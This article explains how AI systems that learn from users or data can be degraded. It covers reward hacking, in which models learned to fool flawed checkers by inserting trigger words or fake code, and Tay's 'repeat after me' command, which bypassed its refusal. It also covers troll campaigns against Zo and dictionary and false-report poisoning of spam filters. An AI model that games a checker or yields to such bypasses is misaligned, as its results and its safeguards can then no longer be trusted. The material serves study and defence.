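# How hostile or noisy surroundings can harm AI systems that learn from them

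## How machines learn from their surroundings and how that can make them worse

Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour mainly from examples and feedback rather than from rules written by programmers. Some keep learning after release from the messages, ratings, corrections and web pages they encounter. Such learning can improve a system, but it can also make it worse, because the people who supply the examples and feedback may be mistaken, unrepresentative or malicious, and the learning procedure itself cannot distinguish good data from bad.

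The idea that machines could learn from their surroundings is about as old as the field of AI. In the "Learning Machines" section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to write an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Part of the teaching would use punishments and rewards. A punishment makes whatever shortly preceded it less likely to happen again, and a reward makes it more likely. Neither definition, he noted, presupposes feelings in the machine. He had taught one such "child-machine" a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

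Turing also noted that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives no more information than the number of them. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a language too. In his example, the machine holds as established facts that the teacher has said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. Its obedience depends mainly on the second statement, but his sketch has no provision for a teacher who is wrong or a stranger who passes for the teacher. The nearest he came was a joke that the machine would need its own tuition because the other children at school would make "excessive fun" of it. He did foresee that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

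Later classifications of AI danger gave the surroundings less attention than one might expect. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) has a category called "Environment", but its examples include an AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory. It puts lying to a deployed AI under "On Purpose", and learning from bad data, with the swearing of IBM's Watson system as the example, among causes internal to the machine. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this scheme as the starting point for its own. Sorting by cause is useful, but here it separates cases that work in the same way, because a user who lies and a user who is honestly mistaken both reach the system through the same channel.

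### Weights, updates and frozen models

A language model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. They start out random. During training the model produces an output, a procedure measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and every weight then shifts a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

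new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope for each weight measures how fast the error grows as that weight increases. One round of changes to the weights, based on new data, is called an update. Developers repeat updates until the outputs are good enough, and nobody chooses the individual weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and picks up general patterns. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the reward, serves the same purpose as Turing's two signals.

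The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for developing a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it. The developer may collect users' feedback for months, fine-tune a new version on it and test that version before release. In continual learning, the model learns while people use it, so each suggestion they accept or reject can change its weights.

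Descriptions of current products sometimes blur this difference. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* counts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among systems that adapt constantly to new data and feedback. This fairly describes a series of versions over a year or two, but it is misleading about any one conversation, because praising a frozen model in a chat doesn't change its weights. Some companies take an intermediate approach and retrain on users' reactions every few hours. Shorter intervals leave people less time to inspect the new data.

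### Why anyone wants learning in use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant to illustrate the limits of a model that stops learning after training. A version trained in January does not know about a software library released in March. It cannot pick up one team's conventions, and it repeats a mistake that the same user has corrected a hundred times. Periodic retraining fixes the first problem slowly and the other two hardly at all, because a general update is unlikely to include the habits of one office.

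Another argument for training AI systems on real users is that it avoids the errors that simulated users introduce. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model. Developers normally train such models in simulated coding environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder, and the simulation's errors carry over into the training. Cursor is also exploring whether live training could fit the model to particular organisations whose code differs from the average.

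A technical obstacle to this is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge in the same weights that new learning changes, so learning something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers work around this by mixing old material in with the new, or by adding a small set of trainable weights while keeping the original ones frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is also stored in those shared weights, and nothing protects it from being overwritten.

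In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models. Lawfare likewise reported that computer scientists had yet to make it robust enough for large language models, but said there were strong incentives to solve the problem. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May 2026 investor meeting, which the company has not confirmed. In it, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek apparently called continual learning central to its research. Simpler systems have long learned this way. Transformer points out that social media feeds already adjust to their users in real time.

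### Imitation, reward and stored notes

Surroundings can change a system in three ways, the most direct of which is imitation. A model trained on text learns to produce similar text, and the training measures only how closely the two match. If the training data includes people's messages, it includes their abuse as well as their facts and manners. Keeping any of this out requires a separate filter to select which inputs the system may learn from.

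With reward, users react to the behaviour instead of supplying it. The developer turns their reactions into a feedback signal, which can be anything users do that yields a score, such as clicking a thumbs-up, complaining in a follow-up message or keeping a suggested edit. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common. Preference tuning, a common variant, makes approved answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Turing's remark about information applies here, because a thumbs-up is a single yes that does not show whether the user liked the answer's accuracy, brevity or compliments. Training will reinforce whatever the approved answers have in common. Written reactions carry more information but are still ambiguous. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one user's reply may imply several changes that belong to different situations, or may offer no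 reliable basis for a lasting change.

The same work notes that a model can often improve its answer while the user's correction is available to it, but that the improvement disappears once the correction does. One way round this is persistent memory, which is text that the assistant saves and rereads in later sessions. It changes the assistant's behaviour without changing its weights. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested persistent memory on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. After each task an agent received feedback, which after a failure could include the verified sequence of correct actions. Verified feedback is a generous assumption, and the experiment deliberately did not examine how noisy feedback would be in a real deployment.

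The routes differ most in how hard it is to undo a bad lesson. Someone who finds a harmful note can delete it, but a harmful pattern in the weights has no single, known location. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing one to brain surgery that nobody can yet perform reliably. A developer who has kept an earlier version of the model can still return to it, a step known as rollback, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The developer must also first notice that something is wrong and work out when it began.

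### Random noise, systematic error and poisoning

Errors in the data an AI system learns from come in kinds that behave very differently. One kind, random noise, tends to cancel out. Suppose a company asks users to rate the quality of an answer from 1 to 5, and honest ratings average 3.0, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single rating from the average) of 1. Users misread, hurry and click the wrong star, but these mistakes don't consistently push ratings up or down. The typical error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, so it is 0.10 with 100 ratings and 0.01 with 10,000.

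If 5% of the raters give a 5 whatever they see, the average becomes 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.10. The extra 0.10 does not depend on the number of ratings, so collecting more will not remove it. Errors that push in the same direction are called systematic error. A larger sample makes the result more misleading because the margin of error narrows around the wrong value. At 10,000 ratings, the usual margin runs from about 3.08 to 3.12, which excludes the true value of 3.0.

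If the company forgets to cap the scale and the same 5% enter 100, the average jumps to 7.85. The median, the value with half the ratings below it and half above, hardly notices. For honest ratings that follow a bell curve the results are:

| Ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% always give 5 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| 5% enter 100, no cap | 7.85 | 3.07 |

The median limits how much harm an extreme entry can do, because it depends only on which side of the middle each entry falls. It does not remove the bias, and neither does more data, which reduces only the error from random noise. On the capped scale, the median lowers the error only from 0.10 to 0.07. Formal limits also restrict how large a share of corrupted data any method can tolerate.

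Surveys show the same effect at large scale. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records for May to September 2021. Both surveys overestimated first-dose uptake. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a more carefully designed survey with a median sample of 2,700.

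The 5% in the ratings example could be sincere enthusiasts or the seller's friends. The average is the same either way, so the motive cannot be inferred from the ratings alone. Deliberately supplying such inputs so that the system learns what its makers do not want is called poisoning. Unlike enthusiasts, who keep giving 5s, a poisoner can adapt. An attacker who finds that the company discards entries above 5 will switch to 5s or recruit more accounts. ServiceNow studied attackers who watch a system learn and choose each new input accordingly, and it also used estimating an average as its worked example.

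An attacker who can see when a system acts on its score can also do more harm by submitting a false rating shortly beforehand. For example, a system might keep a running score and move it a tenth of the way towards each new rating. If the score is 3.0, a single uncapped rating of 100 raises it to 12.7, and after ten more ratings of 3 it is still about 6.4.

### What training does to an error

A rating error of 0.10 can change which answers a system learns to give, even though the same error might be harmless in a published average. Suppose a plain answer has an honest average of 3.05 and a flattering one 3.00, but 5% of raters give every flattering answer a 5. The flattering answer now averages 3.10, so training favors it. Each update makes flattering answers a bit more common, and the error affects more and more of the system's output.

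Researchers can study this cleanly when a program marks answers as right or wrong, because they can add known kinds of error to the marking. If the checker reverses 20% of its marks at random, a right answer receives the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours right answers, so learning should continue in the same direction, only more slowly. At 50% the gap is zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors and report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that roughly matches this description. With the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, the open model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%, where the simple calculation predicts only slower progress.

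Systematic errors can do far more damage, because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and rigged the checker to accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began opening their answers with it but still reasoned mostly correctly, and their progress stalled at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", they began writing snippets of code and giving an arbitrary number as the result. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The models scored about 20% before training.

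The difference came from the behavior that accompanied the word. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum, but not if it only pretends to run a program. How often the checker made mistakes at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much harm they would do. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part on one side of the correct value. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because every remaining mistake pushed them in the same direction.

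Wrongful rejections did less harm than wrongful approvals. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. The experiments used planted errors in a single arithmetic task, and real feedback probably mixes several faults at once. Still, the results suggest that when a system learns from people's approval, approving wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting right ones.

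Longer training did not reliably help, but occasional accurate marking did. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker for one training step in ten, the stalled models largely recovered, while the collapsing ones needed it for every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept the rewarded habit while also learning to do the sum. An accurate checker is easy to write for sums, but there is usually none for advice, conversation or news summaries, so users' reactions have to be used both to train the system and to test it.

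## Tay, the chatbot Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours

The best-known example of users apparently making an AI system worse is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew the next day. Much of the surviving evidence points to a command that made Tay repeat whatever anyone typed, a simpler fault than in the usual account, where trolls (people who cause trouble online for fun) taught it to be racist.

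Tay imitated the slang of an American teenager. CNNMoney (2016) described it as one central program that anyone could talk to through Twitter or the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

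A few hours after Tay's launch, a post on the anonymous message board 4chan linked to its account and encouraged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Soon Tay was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Twitter users complained, and Microsoft began deleting tweets. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that the company also blocked some of the users who had prompted them. Other users objected to the clean-up under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. Shortly after midnight, Tay signed off with a tweet about humans needing sleep. In about 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

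Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. In its first statement, the company called Tay a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a second statement, which DW quoted, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability, that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it took full responsibility. The first statement suggests that Tay had learned something bad, whereas Lee's suggests that it was vulnerable to attack, and these two faults would need different repairs.

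Tay came back by accident on 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described it tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and told reporters that it had activated Tay during testing (The Star, *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, 2016). Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggested that the sentence might be an automatic reply to people who wrote too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself and kept answering. If so, the second failure came from a fixed rule rather than from learning.

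### Tweets that users dictated

Anyone who wrote "repeat after me" to Tay could make it post their next message. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, but it posted the remark he wanted after he gave the "repeat after me" command. So Tay had some protection against hateful topics, but the command bypassed it.

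The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) and argued that nobody had taught Tay anything. In the routine he described, the user gives the command, Tay agrees, the user types something offensive, and Tay posts it. The user then takes a screenshot of only the last step, which makes the tweet look spontaneous. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were "almost always dictation". He published only a small, non-random sample, so readers cannot check the proportion. The Verge's search supports his claim for many of the worst tweets, but not for all the objectionable ones.

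Tay's "repeat after me" command probably came from ordinary programming. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, suggested in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that it was left over from ALICE, a free chatbot that answers from hand-written rules. He found a version of ALICE's rules with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". His evidence is indirect, since he had no access to Tay's code. When he tried the standard version of ALICE, "repeat this" produced an echo, but "repeat after me" produced only three dots.

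If Thomas is right about the kind of rule, users could dictate tweets to Tay without changing its weights. A frozen model with the same rule would have posted the same tweets, and rolling Tay back to the version from launch morning would not have helped, because that version had the rule too.

Trolls also misused a picture game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and captioned it. Given a picture of Hitler, Tay added the words "swag alert", a joke that depended entirely on the choice of photograph. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) lists this among Tay's best-known offences.

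### Answers to leading questions

In other cases, users steered Tay towards a statement without dictating the words. CNNMoney reported that some people had found a way to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. One tweet that DW quoted begins with "Okay" and then blames Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it reads like agreement with something a user had just claimed.

Tay's design made this easy. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a study of Tay's successor that Brinkman co-wrote as a Microsoft employee, explain that Tay kept people engaged by repeating and elaborating on their statements. They place it in the tradition of ELIZA, a 1960s program that simulated a psychotherapist by repeating people's own words back to them. A chatbot like this agrees with the opinions its users express, but that agreement need not last beyond the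 conversation.

One notorious answer fits this explanation less well. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that when someone asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay replied "It was made up" with an emoji of clapping hands. The question invites a denial but does not contain one, so the words must have come from somewhere else. They could have come from that day's trolls, or from the original training data, since people who ask this question online are often deniers and a program that looks for a typical reply may well find one of theirs.

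### What Tay may have learned

The case that Tay learned from its users rests on offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. The most quoted one came in an unremarkable conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum took this as a sign that Tay had internalised the trolls' language. The Verge thought Tay seemed to be absorbing some of the abuse, and also cited a hostile remark about the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner that no user had told Tay to repeat.

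These tweets show that Tay could produce offensive text that no user had dictated, but not when it learned the material. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* attributed such language to the data Microsoft had trained Tay on. That is plausible for the Gervais tweet, which makes no sense even as propaganda and looks like familiar fragments in the wrong order. Any large collection of public text mentions Hitler often enough to supply those fragments.

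Tay's opinions also did not move in one direction. The Verge noted that within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now", and that it both insulted Jenner and called her a hero. A flood of similar abuse is a systematic error, so if Tay had been learning from it quickly, its answers should have become steadily more hostile. The inconsistency is only weak evidence against learning, because friendlier users were talking to Tay at the same time and it could have picked up phrases from both groups.

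A better test would use accounts that had taken no part in the abuse to ask the same neutral questions of two versions of Tay, one from launch and one from 16 hours later. If the later version gave more hateful answers, that would suggest Tay had learned from the abuse. Only Microsoft could have run this comparison, and it has never published one.

Microsoft also never disclosed how Tay learned. Users' messages might have changed its weights during those 16 hours, gone into a store of phrases for reuse, or only adjusted its replies to the person who sent them. Changed weights would carry one user's abuse into everybody's conversations, and stored phrases could do the same until someone deleted them, but a personal profile would mostly return the abuse to the user who wrote it. Microsoft's statements about tailoring at launch suggest personal profiles. So does a remark by one of its developers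 that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you", which Walker (2016) quoted more fully than most in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*. CNNMoney's description, in which the central program picks up new language as people talk to it, suggests something that all users shared. Lee's apology did not settle the question or explain what the vulnerability was.

The learning account has still become standard. PromptRiskDB reproduces the entry on Tay from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that security specialists use. According to the entry, attackers used the "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users unprompted. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* likewise describes a model that trained itself on hostile messages. Both accounts assume that the dictated or abusive text entered the data Tay learned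 from, which Microsoft never confirmed. The company's first statement comes closest to confirming it but gives no mechanism, and Lee's explanation a day later attributed Tay's behaviour to an exploited flaw.

Dictation is therefore well documented, and leading questions probably explain many of the other tweets. Tay may also have learned from its attackers, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it did, so it is a poor example of poisoning despite its fame. A clearer example is Bot or Not?, a game Anthony Garvan made in 2014 in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program learned from its earlier conversations, and according to NDTV's short history of racist bots, it became racist after the game grew popular on the discussion site Reddit.

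### Why the safeguards failed in public

Microsoft had taken precautions. Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, studied how diverse groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it under various conditions. It had cleaned and filtered the public data used for training. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014, which Lee said about 40 million people were using.

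Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity and the like, but such filters can miss a sentence that praises Hitler without using a vulgar word. Microsoft cleaned the training data before the launch, but CNNMoney and The Verge both concluded that it didn't seem to do anything similar with what users typed afterwards.

Trials with small groups had a different weakness, since they could easily miss rare hostile users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is determined to make a chatbot post slurs. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such user is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For a trial with 200 people, this is about 2%. Tay quickly gained more than 50,000 followers on Twitter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), and for a group that size the chance is over 99%. The figures of one in 10,000 and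 200 are invented, but the gap remains wide for any rare kind of user. On a message board, one person who finds a way to do this can also tell thousands of others within minutes, which volunteers in a company's study have little reason to do.

XiaoIce's good record was mainly evidence about its own users. Ethics Unwrapped reports that they sent it an average of 60 messages a month and that many regarded it as a friend. People who confide in a chatbot are unlikely to sabotage it, and in China they also write under state censorship. Lee presented Tay as a way to find out whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture. That change of surroundings also made XiaoIce's good behaviour a poor guide to Tay's.

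Tay and XiaoIce may not have worked in the same way. CNNMoney called them similar, but Brinkman and Grudin do not include Tay among the four Microsoft chatbots they name as "siblings" built on the same technology. Those four are XiaoIce, Rinna in Japan, Ruuh in India and Zo, which replaced Tay in North America in late 2016.

Zo was exposed to the same kind of public as Tay but stayed in service until 2019. It took most of its replies from an index of more than 80 million pairs of statements and responses, which engineers had collected from public forums and editors kept clearing of unsuitable entries. Zo stored little from a conversation beyond a few names and similar details, so its users had few ways to teach it anything. BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot from Meta, was instead meant to learn from its users, even though some of them were trolls.

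Users could still try to trick Zo, and Microsoft put most of its effort into preventing that. When a message contained a phrase from a list of triggers, Zo gave a stock reply that changed the subject, and repeated offences led to a timeout. The list soon passed 100,000 entries. Words such as "sausage", "shoot" and "weed" needed extra analysis because they are usually harmless. Staff also joined the trolls' message boards to read their plans.

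The main test was an attack organised by users of 4chan and 8chan. Over six days, more than 900 people sent Zo almost 200,000 messages. Microsoft's monitors noticed the attack early because the word "Tay" suddenly grew on a live display of the most common words in users' messages. They blocked each new trick as it appeared until the attackers gave up. Automatic blocking alone would probably have missed much of this, since Brinkman and Grudin found that trolls took care to avoid triggering it and so set it off less often than angry users and those who wanted sexual conversation. Protecting Zo was expensive, and the work harmed some employees' mental health.

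## Spam filters that learn from attackers' mail

Spam filters are easier to study than Tay because the code of some is public, and anyone can train a filter with and without hostile mail and count the extra mistakes. Filters have to keep learning because spammers keep changing their wording, and a filter that stops learning soon goes out of date. But the same spammers write much of the mail that filters learn from.

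*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), showed that an attacker could ruin SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, just by sending it mail. They considered an organisation that runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all incoming mail, including the attacker's. They assumed that the attacker could write the text of a message but not its headers (the technical lines about sender and route), and that every attack message would be labelled "spam" in the training data. That label is correct, and the harm comes from the words the attacker puts in the messages.

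### How SpamBayes scores words

SpamBayes splits each message into words and similar fragments. It gives each word a score between 0, typical of good mail, and 1, typical of spam:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of good mail with the word)

A word that appears in 2% of spam and 8% of good mail scores 0.2. For rare words, SpamBayes pulls the score towards a preset value, because a handful of messages is weak evidence. These scores are the filter's weights, and the filter updates them by counting again with the new mail included.

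SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing the most extreme scores and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels a message as good if the result is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise. Labeling a good message "unsure" is nearly as bad as labeling it spam, since the user has to go looking for it.

Each word's score depends only on how many spam and legitimate messages contain it. This makes the filter quick to train, but it also lets an attacker raise any word's score by putting that word in spam, without weakening the attack's effect on other words.

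### A dictionary sent as spam

In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills a message with tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the filter trains on that message as spam, it slightly raises the spam score of every word in it. Suppose the filter has 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and the word "meeting" appears in 100 good messages and 5 spam ones. Its spam score is about 0.05. After 101 attack messages the score is 0.51, so the filter ignores the word and it no longer helps a message get through. Office mail is also full of rarer words, such as colleagues' surnames. A surname that appears in 10 good messages and no spam goes from about 0 to about 0.91, so the filter now treats it as evidence of spam.

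Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on real mail from the energy company Enron, mixed with spam. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of the training data (101 messages added to 10,000), the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of good mail. At that point most users would be better off without the filter, and turning it off would let the spammer's mail through.

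The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message in it was so long. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An ordinary email affects the scores of perhaps a few hundred words, while each attack email affected 90,000. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, but an attacker could then spread the words over more messages.

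A focused attack needs fewer words because it aims at one expected message. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid could send spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. The attacker has to guess the bid's wording, but a partial guess can be enough. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted messages. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets. Missing some words did little to weaken the attack, since the missed words became only slightly less suspicious.

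### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before the filter learns from it. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail. It trains one small filter on the 20 and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on the test messages. It repeats this with five different draws and averages the results. If the new message does too much harm, RONI leaves it out of the real training data. The training sets must be small because one message among 10,000 would change the filter too little to measure.

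RONI caught every dictionary attack message in the trial and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the small filter stop recognising at least 6.8 good messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for each ordinary spam message. The gap is not wide, and only about half of the 50 test messages were good, so even an ordinary spam message could make the filter miss a noticeable share of them. Nelson and colleagues called the results preliminary.

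Focused attacks got past RONI completely because they affect how the filter handles a message that has not arrived yet, and RONI tests on old mail. This could also make it reject legitimate messages about something new. RONI would work less well if attackers had already contaminated the mail it samples.

RONI also takes a lot of computation. Each new message needs at least five extra rounds of training and 250 test decisions, so 10,000 messages need at least 50,000 rounds and 2.5 million decisions. That is manageable when training means counting words, but not when it means fine-tuning a large language model. On a small scale, people can do something similar by hand. When a member of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested that RONI might be worth implementing, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something like it intuitively when training his filter manually.

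Another defence raised the filter's thresholds and left the training data unchanged. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam, so higher thresholds might still separate them. With this change SpamBayes never labelled good mail as spam, but even when the attack was only 1% of the mail, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", which users would then have had to sort themselves.

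### False reports to Gmail

Nelson and colleagues noted that attackers could do more if their mail entered training as good mail, because they could then teach the filter to let spam through. The "not spam" button in webmail services offers a way to do this. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who used automated programs to control many hijacked accounts and vote that their own spam was legitimate.

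Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's work against abuse, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried the same tactic on Gmail, reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off its filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gave no figures for how much spam got through as a result, so his account doesn't show how well the tactic works.

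He first advises limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. Developers should then run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and see how far their decisions differ. Finally, the new filter must pass a release gate, which means correctly judging a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages before it goes into service. This takes far less computation than RONI because it needs one test per update instead of one per message, but a failed test does not show which messages caused the problem. The test is also unlikely to detect an attack on a kind of message that the collection lacks.

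Bursztein acknowledged that per-user limits encourage attackers to obtain more accounts, and there is a busy black market in accounts. Gmail therefore combined several learned filters with other evidence, such as the sender's reputation, so that an attacker had to fool all of them at once.

People can also use reports to get legitimate material punished. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Bursztein advised always checking reports against other evidence before imposing a penalty.

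### How much error a learner can survive

These defences were responses to particular attacks. Theorists have asked more generally how much bad data any learning method could withstand, and the answer depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird studied random errors. In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers, but sometimes misses a hidden package or blames an innocent person. Each traveller's label is wrong with the same probability, *r*, independently of the others. The official has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded cases.

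The right rule disagrees with a record only when the label is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is *r*. A rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*r* = *r* + *d*(1 − 2*r*)

This is greater than *r* whenever *r* is below one half. With 40% of the labels wrong, the right rule fails to match 40% of the records, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers fails to match 42%. The difference is small, but a large enough sample will show it. The difference disappears when *r* is exactly one half, because each label is then as likely to be wrong as right.

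The number of examples needed rises steeply on the way there. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules and the official wants to be 98% sure of ending up with one that is wrong at most 10% of the time. According to Angluin and Laird's formula, these numbers are enough:

| Labels wrong at random | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,300 |
| 20% | 6,400 |
| 40% | 57,600 |
| 45% | 230,300 |

The formula covers only the amount of data, and finding the best rule can still take an impractical amount of computing. However, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that researchers can adapt many fast learning methods to tolerate any rate of random error clearly below one half.

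Malicious errors are much more damaging. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, an adversary replaces a fixed share of the examples with anything it likes. The learner can guarantee an error below *e* only if that share is less than *e*/(1 + *e*). For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose that personal letters are certainly good mail and lottery offers are certainly spam, but the learner has to work out which of two rules is true. Under rule A, newsletters are good and receipts are spam. Under rule B, it is the reverse. In either case the disputed kind makes up 10% of genuine good mail, and the adversary controls 1/11 of the examples. The mail labelled "good" then looks like this:

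| Labelled "good" | If rule A is true | If rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Personal letters | 9/11, genuine | 9/11, genuine |
| Newsletters | 1/11, genuine | 1/11, planted |
| Receipts | 1/11, planted | 1/11, genuine |

The mail labelled "spam" follows the same pattern, with lottery offers in place of letters. The learner receives the same mixture whichever rule is true, so it can only guess. A wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the good mail and 10% of the spam.

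This is a worst-case result for a learner that must succeed on any mixture of examples, against an adversary who knows the true rule, the mixture and the learner's internal state. It holds even if the learner has unlimited data and computing power. The possible rules must include a pair like A and B, which agree about some examples of each kind and disagree in both directions about others. Kearns and Li call such a set of rules distinct, and all the sets they studied qualify. A learner with a narrower task or a less informed opponent may do better.

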